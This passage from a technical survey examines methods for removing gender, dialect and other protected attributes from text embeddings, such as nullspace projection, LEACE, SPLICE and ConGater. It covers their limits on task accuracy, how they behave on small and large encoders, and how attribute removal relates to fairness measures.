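Perfect erasure makes the first part zero. The second part is at most H(*h* | *z*), the same limit as in Simai and colleagues' theorem. The minimum loss is therefore the information about gender in the embedding, which cannot exceed one bit when there are two genders.

Even one bit can matter for task accuracy, because the limit counts all information, whether or not the task needs it. In the example with the values 0, 1 and 2, exactly one bit can survive, namely whether the value is 1. That bit reaches the limit but does not help predict occupation, because half of the people with the value 1 are nurses and so are half of the others.

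The paper derives erasure functions for data with a finite number of possible embeddings, more possible embeddings than groups, and no embedding that occurs in more than one group. In its basic example, each of two groups has two embeddings, and all four are equally common. The function pairs each embedding from one group with one from the other and gives both the same output. The output reveals nothing about the group and keeps one bit of information about the embedding, the most that any function can keep under that condition.

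Every pairing keeps the maximum amount of information about the embedding, but some pairings lose the information the task needs. If the function pairs female nurses with male nurses, the output still identifies the occupation. Pairing female nurses with male surgeons keeps just as much information about the embedding, but none about occupation. The method doesn't use task labels, so the theory gives no reason to expect the useful pairing.

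Pairing also requires the same list of probabilities in each group. Suppose women's two embeddings are equally common, while men's have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The paper states that the limit is then out of reach. That is right for a function with one fixed output per embedding, but a function that makes random choices can reach the limit with three outputs:

| Original embedding | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
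|---|---|---|---|
| Women, first (50%) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women, second (50%) | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Men, first (90%) | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Men, second (10%) | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Each output is equally common among women and men, so it reveals nothing about gender, but someone who knows both the output and the gender can still identify the original embedding. The functional representation lemma guarantees that a function with both properties exists whenever the embedding determines the group. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) uses the lemma to design such functions.

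Zamani and colleagues also describe a case in which hiding gender removes all the information in the embedding. With two genders, this happens when the embedding has only two possible values and the share of women differs between them. If the embedding in the earlier example, with base rates of 80% and 20%, contains only the correct answer ("nurse" or "not a nurse"), any function of it that hides gender must also hide the answer, so accuracy falls to 50%. Reaching the 70% allowed by the base-rate bound requires an embedding that also reveals gender, because the function has to treat female and male nurses differently to even out the rates. An erasure method can therefore preserve less accuracy when the encoder has already discarded every other trace of gender.

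In this example, allowing a little leakage, so that a probe can identify gender with 55% accuracy, raises the best task accuracy from 50% to 58.3%.

In tests on artificial three-dimensional vectors, when the groups had matching probabilities, the paper's perfect erasure functions hid the attribute and reached the limit on how much other information can be kept. Nullspace projection and LEACE kept much of the information but left some about the attribute, while FaRM hid the attribute but lost most of the other information. When the probabilities did not match, the new functions still hid the attribute but kept less information than the limit allows.

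The probabilities for real embeddings are unknown, so the method has to estimate them from a sample, and its guarantee no longer holds exactly. The method still removed much more gender information from GloVe word vectors than the other methods. It also removed more information about religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, with only a slight rise in the error when predicting the comments' toxicity. The probes were small networks with a library's default settings, so stronger probes might find more leakage.

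### When the method removes too much

In Simai and colleagues' tests on BIOS, the autoencoder kept about 18 points more occupation accuracy than Obliviator did without task labels, at the same gender score. The data and embeddings were the same, so the gap must come from the methods.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identified one reason removal can reduce task accuracy. Nullspace projection and adversarial training rely on a classifier to find the attribute, and that classifier often uses task features as well, even when the attribute's own features are sufficient for perfect accuracy.

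The reason is the margin, the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest text. If a linear classifier can separate two groups perfectly, training it for a long time with a standard loss leads it to the boundary with the largest margin. In the table, the first coordinate of each invented embedding represents occupation and the second represents gender.

| Biography | *h* | θ · *h* | *h′* after projection |
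|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | 3 | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | −3 | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Male nurse | (1, −2) | −3 | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Female nurse, less typical | (0.5, 2) | 4.5 | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Male nurse, less typical | (0.5, −2) | −3.5 | (1.2, −0.6) |

The second coordinate is positive for every woman and negative for every man, so a probe can classify gender from it alone. Its margin is then 1, set by the female nurse at (1, 1) and the male surgeon at (−1, −1). Because their occupation coordinates also differ, the probe can place both further from the boundary by using occupation too. The weights θ = (1, 2) give the largest margin, 1.34. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that the probe uses task features in this way whenever those features can separate, by gender, the texts nearest to the ideal boundary.

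Nullspace projection then subtracts the part of each embedding along θ, which changes both coordinates. Before the projection, a fair occupation classifier could label everyone with a positive occupation coordinate a nurse. Afterwards, the same rule depends on gender. It labels the less typical female nurse a surgeon but still labels her male counterpart a nurse, although both had the same occupation coordinate before the projection.

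Later rounds cannot undo this mixing, because a projection discards information. Each round also shortens the embeddings if its probe finds a new direction that they use. Enough rounds can erase all the task information.

LEACE avoids the fault in this example if the first four biographies are equally common. Women's and men's average embeddings then differ only in the second coordinate. LEACE changes only that coordinate, so all nurses end up at (1, −0.5) and all surgeons at (−1, 0.5). But if 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, the averages differ along (1, 2), and LEACE gives the same damaged embeddings as nullspace projection.

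### The same problem with an adversary

Kumar, Tan and Sharma analysed adversarial training with a fixed embedding followed by a trainable linear layer. In their two-dimensional illustration, the layer outputs one number, which is the input to both the task classifier and the adversary.

Suppose the first coordinate represents occupation and the second gender, with the female nurse at (1, 1), the male nurse at (2, −1), the female surgeon at (−2, 1) and the male surgeon at (−1, −1). If the layer outputs only the first coordinate, nurses get positive numbers and surgeons negative ones, with a margin of 1. An adversary that guesses gender from the sign is right for two of the four people.

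If the layer instead outputs 0.96 times the occupation coordinate plus 0.28 times the gender coordinate, the signs stay the same, so the adversary's accuracy is still 50%, but the occupation margin grows to 1.24. Training on the task therefore favours the layer that uses gender, and the adversary's accuracy does not reveal that use. Under further conditions on the texts nearest to the boundaries, the combined loss also favours this layer, so the ideal layer is not a stable end point of training.

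These proofs assume a fixed embedding with separate coordinates for the task and the attribute, two classes for each, and linear classifiers trained for the largest margin. The attribute's coordinates must also separate the groups perfectly. Gender cannot be predicted nearly that well from PAN16 tweets. But if a probe cannot identify gender perfectly, its use of task features is even easier to explain, because they can raise its accuracy.

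### Tests on classifiers that were already clean

Kumar, Tan and Sharma then tested real encoders without these assumptions. They used 10,000 texts from each of three datasets:

- PAN16, with the mention task and gender as the attribute.
- DIAL, with the sentiment task and dialect as the attribute.
- MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where the task was to detect contradictions and the attribute was whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "never".

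They also generated 1,000 artificial texts. The task was to recognise texts made of number words, and the attribute was length, which they changed by adding ten copies of the word "pad".

To build a clean classifier, they trained RoBERTa and a task classifier on texts with only one attribute value, such as tweets by women. Using the attribute could not improve accuracy on these texts, so removing it should leave the classifier unchanged. They then applied nullspace projection using data in which the task label and the attribute agreed in a share κ of the texts. The two are uncorrelated at κ = 0.5 and completely correlated at κ = 1.

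On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On the artificial texts, it eventually fell to 50% at every κ tested, and sooner when the correlation was stronger. Retraining the task classifier after each projection did not prevent the decline.

Stopping early did not solve the problem either. On the artificial texts with κ = 0.8, task accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, the mixing that the theory predicts had already occurred. Changing only the length of a text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal.

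Researchers can rarely edit an attribute in real text so cleanly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma therefore proposed a spuriousness score based on the texts that break the usual pattern, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy on these texts / a clean classifier's accuracy on these texts|

The score is the relative drop in accuracy from a clean classifier to the tested one on the same examples. If the clean classifier is 80% accurate and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. In two sets of experiments on artificial texts with noisy labels, the score correlated with the effect of editing the attribute directly, with coefficients of 0.83 and 0.95. It can still mislead after a severe loss of task information. In this example, a classifier that guesses at random would be 50% accurate and get a score of 0.375, although it does not use the attribute.

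Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI but did not bring it to zero at any adversary strength. On PAN16 and DIAL, it made no significant difference compared with ordinary training. When Kumar, Tan and Sharma started from clean classifiers for MultiNLI and the artificial texts, adversarial training made both more dependent on the attribute. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced this effect on the artificial texts.

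### Which losses were avoidable?

The collapse on MultiNLI is weaker evidence against nullspace projection than it seems. At κ = 0.5, a probe on the clean embeddings predicted negation no better than chance, so the embeddings contained no separate trace of it. At higher κ, the probe could predict negation only from the task features. Any method that hid negation completely would therefore also have destroyed the task information, as in the example where the embedding contained only the correct answer.

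*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) makes this argument with a two-dimensional example about singular and plural verbs, inspired by Kumar, Tan and Sharma's. One direction represents grammatical number and the other represents the verb itself. Because some verbs occur mostly in one form, the verb direction still contains 0.88 bits of information about number after the number direction is erased. Removing that information too would mean erasing the whole embedding, so the paper rejects zero information as the definition of success.

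What to remove depends on the goal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma want to delete the features that the attribute causes and keep the task features, even if those still predict the attribute. That suits a system that should ignore gender in its decisions, but it isn't enough for privacy, because an attacker can exploit any correlation. The clearest fault of removal in their experiments is that it made classifiers that hadn't used the attribute start to use it, which serves neither goal.

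### Attempts to protect the task features

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) trained the attribute classifier and the task classifier together and required their directions to be perpendicular. They repeated this to find all the directions that belong to each, using statistical tests to decide when to stop, and then deleted only the attribute's directions. On MultiNLI and two image datasets, the method kept more task information than earlier methods. However, it assumes that task and attribute, or at least enough of each, occupy perpendicular parts of the embedding. It also gives up the guarantee that no linear probe can recover the attribute.

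*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee. It is designed to delete the same directions as LEACE while leaving the covariance between the embedding and the task label unchanged. This is possible only if the directions in which the embedding covaries with the task label do not overlap with those in which it covaries with the attribute.

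They also proved that SPLICE has no advantage if the operator trains a new linear task classifier on the erased embeddings without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Any two projections that delete the same directions then give identical predictions, because an invertible linear map turns one set of erased embeddings into the other. In the example where 80% of women are nurses, both methods leave only twice the occupation coordinate minus the gender coordinate. SPLICE can rescale this number but cannot restore the occupation coordinate.

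The choice of projection matters if the new classifier is regularised or the operator keeps the old classifier. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested a regularised classifier that recognised professors in BIOS, with gender as the attribute to remove. They strengthened the correlation between gender and being a professor in the training data, but tested on data without it. As the correlation grew, SPLICE kept more accuracy than LEACE, both overall and in the worst-performing combination of occupation and gender.

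One experiment applied LEACE and SPLICE to Llama language models without retraining and measured how much a profession's stereotype and its factual gender, as in "waitress", affected the choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. For factual gender, the factors were 15.71, 12.14 and 24.27, so SPLICE made the model rely on factual gender more than before. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for factual gender fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLICE and 7.68 with LEACE. SPLICE, which preserves the covariance with a label, therefore protected information about factual gender better than LEACE did, but it still changed how much the models relied on that information.

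## Small networks and the loss of task accuracy

ConGater hid much of the gender, age and dialect information in BERT-Base embeddings without measurably reducing task accuracy. On BERT-Mini, which is about a tenth of the size, it reduced accuracy on occupation prediction and mention detection. Masoudian and colleagues suggest that a small network mixes task and attribute information too closely for a gate to separate them easily. Their results only partly support this, because adversarial fine-tuning reduced accuracy about as much on BERT-Base as on BERT-Mini. Some erasure methods preserve more accuracy on larger language models, but those models differ from BERT in much more than size.

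### BERT-Mini and BERT-Base

Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced BERT-Mini in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*. They pretrained 24 BERT models of different sizes to test whether compact models benefit from pretraining as large ones do.

| | BERT-Mini | BERT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer blocks | 4 | 12 |
| Width (numbers per vector) | 256 | 768 |
| Weights | 11.3 million | 110.1 million |

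BERT-Mini runs about 13 times as fast, so it suits settings where computing power is limited. The next table gives Masoudian and colleagues' BERT-Mini results in percent, task accuracy first, then the probe's balanced accuracy. Random guessing would give the probe 20% for age and 50% for the other attributes.

| Method | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
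| Fine-tuning | 82.4 / 65.7 | 79.9 / 92.4 | 91.5 / 65.4 | 91.5 / 40.9 |
| Adapter | 82.1 / 65.2 | 81.3 / 93.5 | 81.5 / 65.5 | 81.6 / 37.4 |
| Fine-tuning, adversary | 81.7 / 60.4 | 79.3 / 81.4 | 90.3 / 58.6 | 90.3 / 27.9 |
| Adapter, adversary | 82.1 / 61.4 | 80.7 / 75.9 | 81.3 / 53.1 | 81.1 / 21.7 |
| ConGater | 81.7 / 59.2 | 81.9 / 62.5 | 90.2 / 56.4 | 89.9 / 21.8 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, ConGater lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on BIOS and by 1.3 (gender) and 1.6 (age) points on PAN16. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points on FDCL18.

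BERT-Mini did worse than BERT-Base on both task accuracy and attribute removal in three of the four comparisons, and better on both for dialect. On BIOS, the gate removed 41% of the probe's margin over chance with BERT-Mini and 50% with BERT-Base. On PAN16, it removed 58% and 73% for gender, and 91% and 94% for age. For dialect, it removed 71% with BERT-Mini and 59% with BERT-Base.

### Testing the intertwining hypothesis

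Masoudian and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis and do not test it. If it were the whole explanation, every removal method should reduce task accuracy more on the smaller network. The table shows how much task accuracy changed when each method removed the attribute, compared with plain fine-tuning for the first two methods and the ordinary adapter for the third. Each ± is one standard error, calculated from the reported spread over three training runs.

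| Method and encoder | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConGater, BERT-Mini | −0.7 ± 0.2 | +2.0 ± 0.6 | −1.3 ± 0.1 | −1.6 ± 0.1 |
| ConGater, BERT-Base | +0.4 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | +0.2 ± 1.0 | +0.2 ± 1.0 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, BERT-Mini | −0.7 ± 0.1 | −0.6 ± 0.7 | −1.2 ± 0.2 | −1.2 ± 0.2 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, BERT-Base | −0.6 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.8 | −1.2 ± 1.1 | −1.2 ± 1.1 |
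| Adversarial adapter, BERT-Mini | 0.0 ± 0.1 | −0.6 ± 0.1 | −0.2 ± 0.1 | −0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Adversarial adapter, BERT-Base | −0.1 ± 0.1 | −0.2 ± 0.2 | −0.2 ± 0.1 | −0.3 ± 0.1 |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered PAN16 accuracy by 1.2 points on both models, from 93.6% to 92.4% on BERT-Base and from 91.5% to 90.3% on BERT-Mini. The losses on BIOS were also nearly equal, so network size affects the loss mainly with the gating method.

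A narrower version of the hypothesis fits this pattern. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the encoder can learn to store task information separately from the attribute. ConGater's encoder learns only from the task loss, and the gates act on embeddings in which the two may be mixed. A small network could therefore produce more entangled embeddings without losing more task accuracy under a method that trains the encoder to remove the attribute.

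The evidence for a size effect is also weaker than it appears from the BERT-Mini losses. Those losses are clearly larger than the spread between runs, but plain fine-tuning of BERT-Base on PAN16 varied by 1.8 points. For gender on PAN16, the gate reduced task accuracy by 1.5 points more on BERT-Mini than on BERT-Base, with a standard error of 1.0. The difference on BIOS was smaller, at 1.1 points, but its standard error was about 0.3, so BIOS is the better evidence. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

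RoBERTa-Base has the same depth and width as BERT-Base, and its accuracy on PAN16 varied by only 0.1 points. ConGater lowered that accuracy by 0.1 points, clearly less than it lowered BERT-Mini's. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered it by only 0.3 points, so when RoBERTa is the large network in the comparison, both methods appear to reduce accuracy more on the small one. But RoBERTa made few errors to begin with, and adversarial fine-tuning increased them by about 20%, compared with about 14% for BERT-Mini.

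FDCL18 does not fit the hypothesis well. Dialect was by far the easiest attribute to predict from BERT-Mini's embeddings, yet task accuracy was higher when the gate hid it. Removing dialect probably did not cause the gain, because the ordinary adapter also beat full fine-tuning, by 1.4 points. This suggests that full fine-tuning did unusually badly on this dataset, which is the smallest of the three, with 52,352 training tweets and 5,888 test tweets.

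Unequal base rates cannot explain why the gate reduced task accuracy more on BERT-Mini than on BERT-Base. Both encoders had the same data, and the base-rate bound limits the accuracy of any classifier. If anything, the bound should constrain BERT-Base more, since its accuracy is closer to the limit.

### Too little capacity

The largest loss of accuracy on BERT-Mini came from using adapters instead of full fine-tuning. Adapters trained without attribute removal reached only about 81.5% on PAN16, ten points below full fine-tuning. Adding an adversary lowered accuracy by at most another 0.5 points. Masoudian and colleagues assume that the adapters lacked the capacity to learn the task.

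Their settings support this. They list a "bottleneck factor" of 12 for PAN16, 8 for FDCL18 and 2 for BIOS. If the bottleneck is the encoder's width divided by this factor, a BERT-Mini adapter for PAN16 compresses 256 numbers to about 21. BERT-Mini's four adapters would then have about 44,000 weights in total, compared with 1.2 million for BERT-Base's twelve. On BIOS, where the bottleneck would be 128, the adapters came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning.

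ConGater uses the same bottleneck settings, so its gates may have been too small as well. BERT-Mini also has only four gates, one after each block, while BERT-Base has twelve and can spread the removal over more steps. Either limitation could have caused the observed losses even if BERT-Mini's embeddings were no more entangled than BERT-Base's.

### Features that share dimensions

Theory gives a reason to expect more mixing in narrow networks. A network may need to represent more features (properties of the text, such as "mentions a hospital") than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how small networks store five features in two dimensions. If the features are common, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest, but if they are rare, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

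Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere, so reading one also picks up part of another. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) describes interference as growing when a network packs more features into the same space. Erasing the gender direction would then also weaken any occupation feature that overlaps with it.

Narrow networks force features to overlap, but the unavoidable overlap with any single direction is small. If *d* features share *m* dimensions, the Welch bound implies that at least one pair has a cosine of √((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))) or more. With 10,000 features, the bound is 0.035 in 768 dimensions and 0.062 in 256. Erasing a gender direction that overlaps with an occupation feature by 0.062 shortens the occupation feature by 0.2%.

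Removing gender takes away more of other features if gender occupies many directions. Fifty directions make up 6.5% of the dimensions in BERT-Base's embedding but 20% in BERT-Mini's, and a randomly placed occupation feature would lose that share of its squared length on average. Features in a trained network can also overlap more than the embedding's size requires, for instance because they often occur together. It is unknown whether BERT-Mini has more of this extra overlap than BERT-Base.

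How much interference matters depends on the decoder used to read the features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two rare features share a single dimension. A decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each. A nonlinear probe could therefore read gender from a narrow embedding even where a linear method could not separate it from occupation.

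Shi and colleagues also distinguish overlapping directions from perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the coordinates. If gender and occupation are perpendicular but use the same coordinates, a gate weakens both, while a projection can delete gender and leave occupation intact. "Intertwined" could mean either kind of mixing, but only overlapping directions result from having too few dimensions. Applying a projection and a gate to the same BERT-Mini embeddings would help show which kind is present.

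Saillenfest and Lemberger varied the width of a BERT embedding without changing the encoder, by choosing how many dimensions LEOPARD keeps. Without LEOPARD's LEACE step and with a batch size of 512, going from 200 dimensions to 50 lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 69.9% and occupation accuracy from 77.5% to 72.6%. Raising the batch size to 8,192 lowered the 50-dimensional embedding's occupation accuracy by another 4.7 points, to 67.9%, while the gender probe's accuracy barely changed, at 69.0%. The experiment also provides little evidence about small encoders, since a full-sized BERT produced all the embeddings.

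### Erasure on larger language models

Akbari and colleagues expected more capable models to separate gender from occupation better, so that erasing gender would reduce occupation accuracy less. They applied Obliviator to BIOS embeddings from four models that they had not fine-tuned. BERT and GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, gave similar trade-off curves. LLaMA-3.2-1B (2,048 numbers) gave a better curve whether or not Obliviator used occupation labels. DeepSeek-7B (4,096 numbers) did about as well as LLaMA when Obliviator didn't use labels, but much better when it did, losing little occupation accuracy even when gender could be predicted no better than chance. With labels, full erasure took about 1,720 seconds on DeepSeek and 750 on BERT, although each encoder update was only 24% slower on DeepSeek.

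They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. This can explain only part of the loss, because the share of women in BIOS differs between occupations and the base-rate bound applies to every model.

Other methods did not work steadily better on larger models. Nullspace projection and FaRM did about as well on LLaMA as on BERT. KRaM, a kernel version of FaRM, removed more gender information from DeepSeek than from LLaMA but lost more occupation accuracy. On GPT-2, which is about the same size as BERT, FaRM and KRaM reduced occupation accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

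Simai and colleagues tested their autoencoder on the same four models. The table gives accuracy in percent at the points they highlight. The last column gives the range for Obliviator without and with occupation labels, from their own runs at about the same gender accuracy.

| Encoder | Occupation before | Occupation after | Gender after | Occupation after Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 | about 74 | about 56 | 56–61 |
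| GPT-2 | – | about 70 | about 58 | 56–65 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 83.4 | about 81 | about 63 | 66–74 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 84.8 | 76.3 | about 57 | 50–70 |

LLaMA lost the least occupation accuracy, about 2 points, but its embedding also leaked the most gender information. The gender probe scored about 9 points above chance (53.7%) for LLaMA and 2 points above for BERT. With weaker erasure, BERT also lost less, keeping 76.3% occupation accuracy at a gender score of 60.4%. BERT and DeepSeek are easier to compare because their gender scores are close. DeepSeek, the larger model, had about 2 points more occupation accuracy after erasure, but it also started 4 points higher, so it lost about 8.5 points and BERT about 6.5.

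The last column also supports Akbari and colleagues' finding of an improvement from BERT to DeepSeek, but only when Obliviator had occupation labels. With the labels, it kept about 61% on BERT and 70% on DeepSeek. Without them, it apparently kept about 56% on BERT and 50% on DeepSeek.

### Why these comparisons do not isolate size

BERT-Mini is shallower and narrower than BERT-Base, so comparing the two cannot show whether the gate's losses come from having fewer blocks, fewer dimensions or fewer weights. Depth may matter more than width for the task, since Turc and colleagues found that pretrained small models benefit much more from extra depth than from extra width.

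The larger language models differ from BERT in more than size. They were trained on different data with a different objective, and the LLaMA and DeepSeek versions that Akbari and colleagues used had also received chat or instruction training. Both studies used the vector of a special token as the embedding for BERT, but averaged the vectors of all tokens for the other models. These differences can matter as much as size. BERT and GPT-2 are similarly large, yet the autoencoder kept about 4 points more occupation accuracy on BERT, with a slightly lower gender score.

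The erasure settings can also favour one model size. After each round, Obliviator keeps only the directions whose importance relative to the strongest direction exceeds a threshold. Akbari and colleagues set this threshold ten times lower for LLaMA and DeepSeek than for BERT, which keeps more directions. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) compares BERT-Base with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and removes 50 directions in its main experiments, which is 6.5% of BERT-Base's dimensions but only 1.2% of the 4,096 in either larger model.

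Simai and colleagues' autoencoder compresses every embedding to 512 numbers, which is two-thirds of BERT's width but one-eighth of DeepSeek's. This compression alone probably does not explain DeepSeek's larger loss, because 512 numbers can hold nearly all of the occupation information. When Simai and colleagues decoded all the DeepSeek embeddings with the same gender label, so that the label added no information, a new probe still predicted occupation with 84.5% accuracy. They do not report how much gender information remained in the 512 numbers.

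### An experiment that would isolate size

Turc and colleagues' 24 models are well suited to a controlled test. They combine six depths with four widths and share the same architecture and pretraining method. Five of them would be enough to start with:

| Blocks | Width | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 11.3 million |
| 12 | 256 | 17.6 million |
| 4 | 768 | 53.4 million |
| 12 | 512 | 54.3 million |
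| 12 | 768 | 110.1 million |

If the loss depends on width rather than depth, the gate should reduce task accuracy less on the 4-block model with 768 dimensions than on BERT-Mini, and adding eight blocks at a width of 256 should make little difference. If it depends on depth, adding the blocks should reduce the loss and widening the model should make little difference. If only the number of weights matters, the models with 53.4 and 54.3 million weights should lose about the same amount of accuracy.

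An experiment to test whether small encoders lose more task accuracy than large ones would need data in which the task label is independent of the attribute, so that differences in base rates don't force a loss of accuracy. It would also need to compare the encoders at equal leakage, measured with the best of several kinds of probe, since a method can always keep more accuracy by removing less of the attribute. It should test each gate with a bottleneck proportional to the encoder's width and with one of fixed size, to distinguish entanglement between the attribute and task information from a lack of gate capacity.

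A control should measure how much task accuracy drops when the gates remove nothing in particular, for instance by training them against an adversary with shuffled gender labels. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used a similar control, comparing the erasure of part-of-speech information with the removal of the same number of random directions. They tested four Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and three LLaMA models, with 7 to 30 billion. Repeating this design with gender would extend the test to models far larger than BERT-Base.

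Three runs per encoder would be too few. Given the spread in BERT-Base's accuracy on PAN16, 36 runs would be needed to bring the standard error of its average accuracy down to 0.3 points. Comparing each trained model with its own gates off and on would probably need far fewer runs, because both scores would share the same encoder and most of the random variation from that training run.

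## Whether removing the attribute makes decisions fairer

A classifier that uses an embedding without any gender information gives each answer equally often to women and men, but it may still be more accurate for one group. In experiments, lower leakage has often failed to narrow these gaps in accuracy, although stronger erasure methods narrowed them on some datasets.

### Three measures of fairness

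The table shows invented predictions for 100 women and 100 men. As in the earlier example, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses.

| Group and true occupation | People | Called nurse | Called surgeon | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Women, surgeons | 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Men, nurses | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Men, surgeons | 80 | 8 | 72 | 90% |

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give each answer at the same rate in every group, whatever the correct answers are. This classifier labels 76% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses, so it misses demographic parity by 56 percentage points.

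Equalized odds compares only people with the same true occupation. The true positive rate is the share of nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, and the false positive rate is the share of surgeons whom it labels as nurses. Both rates must be the same for women and men, but here the true positive rate is 90% for women and 60% for men, and the false positive rate is 20% for women and 10% for men. A weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

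For tasks with many occupations, researchers usually report the true positive rate gap, the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. The root-mean-square form combines the gaps for all occupations into one number. With gaps of 30 points for nurses and 10 for surgeons, it is √((30² + 10²)/2) = 22.4 points. Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight. Each occupation counts equally, regardless of how many people are in it.

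These measures can conflict. When 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, a classifier that made no mistakes would have no true positive rate gap but would miss demographic parity by 60 points.

### What a guarded embedding guarantees

Guarding gender ensures demographic parity, but it can widen the gap in true positive rates between women and men. Suppose a new classifier uses a guarded embedding and labels half of each group as nurses. At best, all 50 women it labels as nurses are nurses, so it correctly labels 50 of the 80 female nurses (62.5%) and all 20 male nurses. For surgeons, the rates are 100% for women and 62.5% for men. The root-mean-square gap grows from 22.4 to 37.5 points, and accuracy falls from 86% to 70%, the highest the base-rate bound allows.

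If the proportion of nurses differs between women and men, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it is useless for distinguishing nurses from surgeons. The share of a group that it labels "nurse" is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by the group's base rate. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for women and men. Because the base rates differ, the shares can then match, as demographic parity requires, only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which means the classifier labels nurses and surgeons "nurse" equally often.

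Guarding the attribute on balanced data guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds or equal opportunity, although Elazar and Goldberg write that it guarantees all three. Suppose half of each gender are nurses, and the encoder stores the correct occupation for women but the result of a coin toss for men. It then stores "nurse" for half of the women and half of the men, so no probe can identify gender. Yet the classifier recognises every female nurse and only half of the male ones. A text encoder could behave somewhat like this if it had learned to represent one dialect much better than another.

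A classifier satisfies equalized odds if the protected attribute can't be recovered from the embeddings within any task class, so that no probe can tell female nurses from male nurses or female surgeons from male surgeons. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), working on medical images, distinguish this within-class independence from overall independence and link both to standard definitions of fairness.

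For a task with two answers and balanced data, the root-mean-square gap has two parts:

gap² = (difference in accuracy)² + (difference in positive predictions)²

This holds because adding the two differences gives the true positive rate gap for one answer, and subtracting one difference from the other gives the gap for the other answer. Guarding the attribute makes the second difference zero, but the first can still take any value. In the coin-toss example, accuracy is 100% for women and 50% for men, so the gap is 50 points.

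### Less leakage without smaller gaps

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared eight ways of training a classifier on fixed embeddings. They used DeepMoji embeddings to classify sentiment on DIAL and BERT embeddings to classify occupations on BIOS. The DIAL training data had an 80/20 imbalance, but its test set was balanced. For each model, they trained a neural probe on the layer just before the prediction. The table gives task accuracy, the root-mean-square gap in points and the probe's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

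| Method | DIAL: task / gap / dialect probe | BIOS: task / gap / gender probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 / 38.8 / 87.9 | 82.3 / 14.9 / 98.0 |
| Nullspace projection | 73.3 / 14.4 / 86.7 | 82.3 / 11.4 / 97.6 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 75.6 / 9.6 / 78.8 | 81.9 / 9.4 / 88.6 |
| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8 / 11.9 / 54.2 | 82.1 / 15.7 / 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within task classes | 74.1 / 15.9 / 80.1 | 81.8 / 14.8 / 84.9 |
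| Resampling | 75.1 / 9.4 / 88.4 | 82.2 / 10.5 / 98.0 |
| Reweighting | 75.2 / 9.9 / 85.7 | 81.7 / 11.6 / 97.2 |
| Attribute as extra input | 76.2 / 9.9 / 100.0 | 83.7 / 9.6 / 100.0 |

Shen and colleagues developed the two contrastive methods, which pull together texts with the same task label and mix texts from different groups, either across the whole dataset or within each task class. Resampling and reweighting change how much each training example counts, without trying to hide the attribute. The last method gives the classifier the attribute and trains it on balanced data so that it doesn't learn a shortcut.

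On DIAL, resampling cut the gap from 38.8 to 9.4 points but left dialect as easy to recover as before, so narrowing the gap does not require removing the attribute. On BIOS, the first contrastive method removed more gender information than any other method, but its gap was slightly larger than with ordinary training. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of occupations. When they kept only two occupations, the method's gap was competitive with those of the other methods.

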